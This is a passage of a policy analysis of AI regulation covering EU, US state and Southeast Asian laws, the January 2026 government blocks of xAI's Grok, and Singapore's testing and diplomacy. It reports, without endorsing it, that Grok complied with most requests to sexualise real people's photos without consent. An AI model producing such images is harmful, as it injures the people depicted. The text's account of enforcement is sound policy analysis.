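The delay may also give slower governments time to prepare. 高 notes that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcing the Act. National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, while the AI Office deals with the models.

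### Three American state laws

Laws in some American states require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and then follow them.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and comply with it. If they significantly change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

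New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for large developers.

| | EU Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
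| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

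The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If delaying a launch would cost it $50 million, a $1 million fine would not justify the delay, even if the fine were certain. A 10% chance of a $600 million fine would justify it, since the expected fine is $60 million, although regulators rarely impose the maximum. Bad publicity and lawsuits could add to the cost of breaking a state law.

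Developers can largely meet the European and Californian requirements with one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on SB 53 and METR's study of existing company frameworks.

### Following a policy and meeting a standard

A law that makes a developer follow its own policy can treat a careful company more harshly than a careless one. Suppose one developer's framework rules out releasing any model that completes more than 2% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, while a second developer promises only to "carefully consider" the results. If both release models that complete 5%, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, though their models are equally dangerous. If the law itself set a limit of 2%, both would have broken it.

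Developers therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, much as penalties for false advertising encourage vague claims. Independent audits don't remove this problem if the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own rules, because a developer with a vague framework would pass.

Such a law can still constrain a developer that has already made a precise promise. Before 2026, a company could publish a strict framework and quietly ignore it before a rushed launch. This is now illegal in California, so the company would first have to change the framework openly, which gives employees, journalists and customers a chance to object. But SB 53 does not require a developer to promise a pause, and it was already in force when Anthropic removed its promise in February 2026.

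The EU combines the two approaches. The developer sets its own thresholds, but the Act requires it to reduce systemic risk, so the AI Office can object that a threshold is too lenient. It is unclear whether the office will do so, because it would need enough evidence to overrule a developer that knows the model much better. Neither the EU nor the three states have set a score that every model must reach, and the EU's compulsory attack test for banks has no passing mark either.

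### Binding rules in Southeast Asia

Vietnam's AI law, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia, took effect on 1 March 2026. It sorts AI systems by how much harm they can do (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). Riskier systems have stricter requirements for documentation, testing, monitoring and human oversight, and some need a certificate before anyone may use them. The certificate requirement could stop a release, which none of the ASEAN guides or Singapore's toolkits can do.

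The law gives organisations a year to make their existing systems comply, and six months longer if they work in finance, education or healthcare. A hospital's existing diagnostic software therefore doesn't have to comply until September 2027. Two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked for an 18-month moratorium, saying companies needed more time. The law began on schedule. It is too early to tell how many products will change, because the first grace period doesn't end until March 2027.

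Malaysia's digital minister told parliament on 5 October 2026 that the government would introduce an AI Governance Bill early in 2027, which would cover all sectors and add to existing laws. In Indonesia, two presidential regulations on AI were awaiting signature in September, one containing a national roadmap and the other covering ethics. The roadmap would probably direct ministries more than companies, so the ethics regulation is more likely to affect products.

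Singapore has not committed to a general AI law, but its ministers' language changed during 2026. In February, MDDI (2026) told parliament that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing". In a written answer in July, MDDI (2026) said that existing laws already dealt with many AI risks, and that the government would act where they proved inadequate. For example, employers who use AI must still follow employment law, and the police already have powers against AI-enabled scams.

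On 17 September, after the break-ins at outside companies had become public, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI to civil aviation. She wrote that passengers board planes because thousands of standards and regulations keep them safe, and that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI". *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) reports that Teo also cited AI Verify and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, as part of the work already under way. Aviation rules are stricter than this testing because they prevent airlines from flying uncertified aircraft, while a company can launch a chatbot even if it failed every test in a Starter Kit.

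In early October Teo said AI companies' existing safeguards were insufficient, partly because malicious users can turn to openly available models (CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026)). Four days later, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering further measures as systems became more autonomous. Singapore was still requesting developers' help rather than ordering it on 13 October, when the national security minister, K Shanmugam, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked leading developers for more transparency and co-operation (AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026)).

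### Where the legal texts come from

Supporters of soft law often hope that voluntary guides will become statutes. The evidence from Southeast Asia so far suggests that the EU is the main model for binding AI laws there. Kashyap describes laws like Vietnam's as a type that the EU pioneered. Many of their principles, such as human oversight, also appear in the ASEAN Guide, so we can't tell from them which document the drafters used. Stronger evidence comes from three features that are in the EU's AI Act but not in the Guide, namely legal categories of risk, certificates, and a requirement that some foreign companies appoint a local representative. These similarities don't prove that the EU was the main model, and Vietnamese officials may have drawn on both documents.

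The ASEAN documents were also poor models for legislation. Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan (2026), in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?*, note that the documents leave implementation largely to each government. They contain little that a legislator could use to define an offence or choose an authority.

Incidents have affected the timing of rules more than their wording. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 after users made sexual images of real people without their consent. The next month, a member of Singapore's parliament cited the blocks when asking whether the government would make content filters and watermarks compulsory. The EU later added a ban on AI systems that generate such images, due to apply from 2 December 2026. Incidents can shape narrow bans like this most directly because what to prohibit is clear. It is much harder to turn a break-in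 during testing into a rule about how developers should test.

Voluntary documents have contributed more to the American and European texts. The largest developers were publishing safety frameworks two years before California required them to. The EU code's rule on releases is close to the written commitments that 16 companies, including the largest developers, had already made in Seoul.

Singapore's toolkits could still play this part, because a law that requires testing also needs a method, and the January Starter Kit offers one for chatbots. MDDI acknowledged in July that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policies. Malaysia's bill will show early on whether other governments use Singapore's methods. Kashyap suggests that banks and hospitals in the region could also use the documentation template in the EU code when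 they ask suppliers for information.

### The case for staying voluntary

The science of testing is immature, and a law could lock in a bad test for years. The EU postponed its rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready, which supports this argument. The number of operations used in training is also a crude measure of danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which was meant to cover only the few most advanced.

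Uncertain science is a weaker argument against requiring disclosure than against requiring a particular score. A government can require a developer to run tests, report the results and give notice of serious incidents without knowing what the right score is. The EU has also kept the details in a code that the AI Office must review at least every two years, so it can improve a test without amending the Act. A drawback is that signatories can decline to sign the new version, although they would still have to show that their own methods satisfy the law.

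Small firms have a stronger case. If a compulsory assessment costs $200,000, it takes a fifth of the annual revenue of a start-up that earns $1 million, but a negligible share of a large developer's. The start-up may drop a useful product or never build it. California and New York avoid most of this problem by limiting their main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the EU code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports. Revenue thresholds are less suitable for deployers, because even a small clinic can harm its patients with a bad diagnostic tool. A lawmaker could instead base the clinic's requirements on how it uses the tool.

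Voluntary guidance also lets ASEAN's members move at their own speed, which matters because some have capable regulators and others have almost none. Tupaz and colleagues accept this advantage but warn that people's level of protection will depend on where they live. A law that nobody can enforce wouldn't solve that problem, so it may be more realistic for a government with few experts to start with a few compulsory duties in sectors it already inspects.

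Kashyap argues that governments don't need to wait for an AI law. Banks and hospitals already have to obey licensing, consumer and data protection rules, and their regulators could tell them now to test AI systems on local data and obtain the supplier's own test results. This would be faster than passing a statute, but it would miss companies that no regulator licenses and would depend on suppliers' willingness to share what they know.

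## Whether a region can constrain developers based elsewhere

In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's American company xAI. Users had been using it to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. The images could spread quickly because Grok is part of X, Musk's social media platform. All three governments restored access within about three weeks, after X or xAI promised changes. This is the clearest case so far of Southeast Asian governments constraining a developer based elsewhere.

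### Three blocks and three sets of promises

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, first sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical safeguards and effective moderation. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report offensive images, according to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency. The MCMC found this inadequate because the risk came from the tool's design.

*Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January and that Malaysia followed a day later. The Philippines ordered its block on 16 January. Its telecoms regulator carried out the order within 24 hours, according to *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (Manila Bulletin, 2026).

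| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Began restoring access | 1 February | 23 January | 21 January |
| Main legal basis | A 2020 ministerial regulation on online services | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 |
| What X or xAI promised | Stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, stricter internal rules and a procedure for incidents | Additional preventive and security measures | To disable features that could create deepfakes, and to exclude pornography |
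| Basis for restoring access | A written commitment | X's confirmation at a meeting | A review based on information from xAI |

None of these legal powers came from an AI law. RRI's *Indonesia Stops Grok AI Over Obscene Content* says that Article 9 of the Indonesian regulation requires operators to make sure their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026) traces the Malaysian order to Section 233 of the 1998 Act. Philippine officials invoked the cybercrime law, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*, from the student newspaper FEU Advocate, also names a 2009 law against child pornography.

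Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, said "Our laws are sufficient; what matters is enforcement and compliance" (Bernama, *OBSCENE CONTENT*, 2026). He also limited the block to Grok and left the rest of X online, which made the block much easier for ordinary users to accept.

Prior experience also helped. *Grok* (Trajano, 2026) points out that all three governments had previously restricted websites over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they already had the legal and technical means to act within days.

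### What the governments checked

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok two days after meeting representatives of X. The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026) reports that the MCMC relied on X's explanations and "initial confirmations", and that the MCMC said it would keep monitoring the service.

The Philippine government was more positive. "We checked the safeguards that xAI has put in place, and we are satisfied," said Renato Paraiso, an official at the country's cybercrime centre. But Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the government based its conclusion on information from xAI. It is unclear how much officials tested for themselves.

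Indonesia restored access to Grok before it had finished checking the measures X claimed to have taken. According to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok*, the ministry said it would verify every measure, keep testing them, and block Grok again if it found violations. This was the strictest of the three arrangements, although the ministry did not announce any test results when it restored access.

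The best evidence of what changed comes from a test by nine Reuters reporters in the United States and the UK. They gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked it to make the people in them look sexually provocative or humiliated. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. On 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). If nothing had changed, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

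These results show why a regulator should run its own tests before it restores access. Nine reporters needed only a few days and some photographs of themselves to run these. The tests don't show that xAI broke its promises in Southeast Asia, because the company had said it would also apply limits by location, and the reporters were elsewhere. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. xAI had changed something, since Grok's public account on X was no longer producing sexual images in the same volume.

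### Whether the blocks changed the product

The blocks constrained deployment by taking Grok off the market for 5 days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and about 22 in Indonesia. Their role in causing the changes to Grok is harder to determine, because other governments were acting at the same time.

Fortune (2026) reports that X had restricted image generation on 9 January, the day before the first block. The UK's media regulator was investigating X and could fine it up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. The EU, France and India had also raised concerns, and on 16 January California's attorney general ordered X and xAI to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. Fines in Britain or lawsuits in California would probably cost X far more than a few weeks without Grok in Malaysia, so pressure from Southeast Asia may have had little influence on the restrictions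 that X applied worldwide.

Two formal notices from Malaysia had produced only replies about user reports, but ten days into the block, X sent representatives to a meeting and confirmed that it had added safeguards. xAI also told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market, according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Pressure from London or California is much less likely to have caused that local promise.

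Voluntary frameworks played no visible part. ASEAN's supplement on generative AI lists deepfakes as a risk, which may have helped officials recognise the problem, but the three governments didn't need a regional text to know that sexual images of children were illegal.

A better testing guide would not have helped much either. The fault was easy to find, and rival chatbots already had safeguards against it. Malaysia had also told the company about it a week before blocking Grok. Of the four steps from joining to acting, the last was the weak one, and the three governments strengthened it by cutting off access to Grok.

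### What a market is worth to a developer

A developer compares the cost of changing its product with what it expects to lose by refusing. It adapts if

C < p × L

C is the cost of the change, p is the chance that a government blocks the unchanged product, and L is the profit the developer would lose from the block. The reasoning is the same as in Segerson and Miceli's model of firms that make promises to avoid a law, except that here the developer changes its product to avoid a block.

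Suppose a developer earns $2 million a year in a small country. The government wants a change that would cost $5 million, and there is a 40% chance that it will block the product for a year if the developer refuses. Refusing costs the developer 0.4 × $2 million = $0.8 million on average, so it doesn't make the change. Even if the block were certain, refusing would cost only $2 million, so the developer would rather leave the country than spend $5 million.

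If ten such countries ask for the same change, the developer still pays for it only once but now stands to lose 0.4 × $20 million = $8 million, so it makes the change.

| Situation | Cost of adapting | Expected loss from refusing | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | $5 million | $0.8 million | Refuse |
| Ten countries, one common change | $5 million | $8 million | Adapt |
| Ten countries, ten different changes | $50 million | $8 million | Refuse |
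| Ten countries that block only if all agree | $5 million | $2.1 million | Refuse |

The developer complies mainly because all ten governments require the same change. Ten separate 40% chances of losing $2 million also add up to an expected loss of $8 million, so the governments don't have to block the product on the same day. But if each wants a different change, the developer faces ten separate decisions and refuses every time. Trajano warns about this kind of fragmentation, and adds that it could leave people unprotected in the countries with the weakest safeguards.

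The last row shows a danger for ASEAN, which decides by consensus. If each of the ten governments has an 80% chance of agreeing to a block, and they decide independently, all ten agree only about 11% of the time. Governments influence one another, so the real chance is probably higher. Still, a few willing governments making the same demand could put more pressure on a developer than a regional body that needs every member's consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted within a week of one another without any ASEAN decision.

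Coordination can also raise p. A small government may hesitate to confront a large American company alone, and an agreed regional standard would make it easier to defend a block as more than a local quarrel. MLex reports that Henry Aguda, technology secretary of the Philippines, which chaired ASEAN in 2026, said the Grok episode could help members align their approaches to AI.

In the Grok case, the change was probably cheap because other developers already had filters against such images and xAI could limit some features by country. If a filter costs $0.5 million, a 40% chance of being blocked in a single country is enough to justify it. Retraining a model or delaying its release everywhere would cost far more, and keeping access to one small market would rarely justify the expense.

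A developer will also look for the cheapest way to get the block lifted. If a government restores access in return for a letter, C is the cost of writing the letter. Checking later whether the developer kept its promise helps deter empty promises, as long as the government is willing to block the product again.

Daily Guardian's *Grok bans expose deep AI governance gaps in SE Asia* points out that users can get around blocks with a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. This weakens the protection and reduces L, because some customers keep using the product.

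### Singapore tests the app stores

Singapore has had a binding code for app stores in force since March 2025, and its regulator, IMDA, has tested whether the stores follow it. The code covers five stores, run by Apple, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Samsung. They must have measures to keep children away from unsuitable apps and to remove harmful apps.

IMDA published its first assessment on 24 October 2026. Its staff had posed as ordinary users to test more than 7,000 apps. They found 65 with harmful content that broke the stores' own policies, and another 24 that should have been rated 18+ but were rated lower (AsiaOne, *IMDA audits 7,000 apps, flags 65 harmful and 24 wrongly age-rated ones*, 2026). Of the 65, 59 contained sexual material (EconoTimes, *Singapore Audit Finds 65 Harmful Apps Across Major App Stores*, 2026). Some used AI to remove the clothes from people in photographs, so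 they did much the same harm as Grok (Koh, *Nudification, murder- and gambling-themed apps flagged in IMDA's first app store audit*, 2026).

The stores removed or re-rated the apps only after IMDA told them what it had found. This is unusually good evidence of a constraint, because the stores had their own rules and reviewers and the apps were still on sale when IMDA contacted them. Without IMDA's findings, at least some of the apps would probably have stayed on sale.

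IMDA also found that some stores did not by default prevent users under 18 from downloading adult apps. Google and Samsung had failed to tell users within six months that an app they had downloaded was no longer available. The stores acknowledged the weaknesses and said they had fixed them or were still working on solutions.

The 65 harmful apps made up less than 1% of those tested. That share is weak evidence of how safe the stores are as a whole unless IMDA chose the apps at random, and the harm also depends on how many people downloaded each one. The assessment was also slow. IMDA's review covered April to December 2025, and the public learned the results almost ten months later.

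Nevertheless, Singapore ran its own tests and published the results, which the three governments in the Grok case had not clearly done before restoring access. It also did not have to pursue each app's developer abroad, because five large companies control the stores. All of them want to do business in Singapore, and each can remove an app in a way that Singapore cannot. A government can reach the developer of an advanced model through similar intermediaries, such as a bank that writes test conditions into its contract.

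The code has a narrower purpose than a test of an advanced model. An inspector can see at once that an app undresses people in photographs, but would need specialist skills and much more time to find out whether a chatbot can help someone break into a power station. The code also does not cover anything users reach through a website.

### Models that a government cannot block

A block works when a company supplies the product from its own servers and earns money from local users. It works much less well when a developer publishes a model's weights, because a government can't block a program that runs on people's own computers without an internet connection. Only after the release can the government punish people who misuse the model or tell app stores and websites to stop offering tools built on it, which may reduce the harm.

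A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing directly from users in Malaysia, so L in the market-access calculation may be close to zero. The developer might still care about its reputation or related paid services, and a country that can threaten those keeps some influence.

Another problem is that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted only after users had made and shared the images. A block can limit how long such harm goes on, but it can't undo an attack on a hospital's computers. Preventing that kind of harm requires a check before release, such as the certificates in Vietnam's new AI law. A government can only require such a check for products that developers want to sell in its market.

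### When the developer holds the product back

Threatening to block a model doesn't constrain a developer that isn't offering it. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a government outside that group had the opposite problem from Malaysia's, because it wanted the model and could not get it. Attackers abroad with a similar model could still target its banks and hospitals. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that Singapore's cybersecurity agency responded by urging firms to install security updates and strengthen their login checks.

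IMDA did not object to the restriction. It said Anthropic's approach was one way of ensuring security, because early access lets trusted partners strengthen their defences. That makes early access valuable, and Anthropic decides who gets it, so a government that hopes for early access to the next model has a reason not to antagonise the company.

On 14 October 2026, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry, promising technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore does not receive priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Evaluators who first see a model at release can still find faults and press for fixes, but they can't influence the decision to release it.

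Singapore also depends on Claude. It ranks second of 121 countries in Claude use relative to population, and more than 1,500 officers at its government technology agency use Claude to build and maintain digital services. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to listen to Singapore. But blocking Claude would disrupt the government's own work, whereas Grok's users could easily switch to another chatbot. A threat by Singapore to block Claude would not be very credible, because a block would hurt the government more than Anthropic.

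Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is a major investor in Anthropic and led its $30 billion funding round in February 2026. The investment may make Anthropic more willing to listen to Singapore. It also gives the state a financial interest in the company's success, which is awkward because the government might one day have to restrict the company's products.

### Chips and political pressure

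A country that blocked a foreign model could in principle run another one itself, for instance one with published weights. It would need advanced chips to serve many users, and the United States controls much of the supply. CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US introduced new restrictions and licensing requirements on sales of such chips to Singapore. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said legitimate businesses would continue to have trusted access.

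Washington can withhold chip licences in a dispute. It doesn't need to threaten this explicitly, because a government that needs chips will consider the risk before it restricts an American developer. The concern has some basis, since Trajano mentions a row between the US and the UK over British action against Grok. Even so, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked an American chatbot despite their ties to the United States. The harm in that case was obvious, and the blocks were narrow and temporary. A long ban on a leading model over a disputed safety test would be much harder to defend.

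### Singapore's search for wider agreement

Singapore has tried to get around these limits by working with companies and other governments. On 12 June 2026, IMDA signed a memorandum with Microsoft to develop ways of testing AI models, including their safety in different languages. The two will also explore how Singapore could access advanced models for testing.

The partnership could make tests more useful in Southeast Asia, where a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Malay or Thai. Microsoft has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. But IMDA accepts that Microsoft is not a leading developer of advanced models in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are, and selling access to another company's model doesn't give Microsoft the power to delay that model's release. Microsoft has signed similar agreements with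 the British and American governments, so the arrangement doesn't show that Singapore has any special influence.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that countries should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that he called for rigorous testing before deployment and suggested an international institution to set common technical standards. He compared the institution to the agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy. He also said it was too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

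That same week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It calls for binding international oversight of the most advanced models instead of self-regulation by companies. The declaration is not legally binding, and the convention is only a proposal. The convention would probably begin with general duties, as the 1985 treaty on the ozone layer did.

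The proposal addresses the main weakness of a small market. If the signatories agreed to admit only models that had passed a common test, a developer that refused would risk losing access to the whole EU as well as Singapore. Developers would also have only one set of requirements to meet. Such an agreement could put some pressure on developers even without the United States and China, but it would be far stronger with them, because most of the leading developers are based there.

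Testing before deployment would also require developers to hand over models they have not yet released. Singapore's memorandum with Microsoft commits the two sides only to looking for ways to get access, and its memorandum with Anthropic leaves the company free to decide when Singapore sees a new model.
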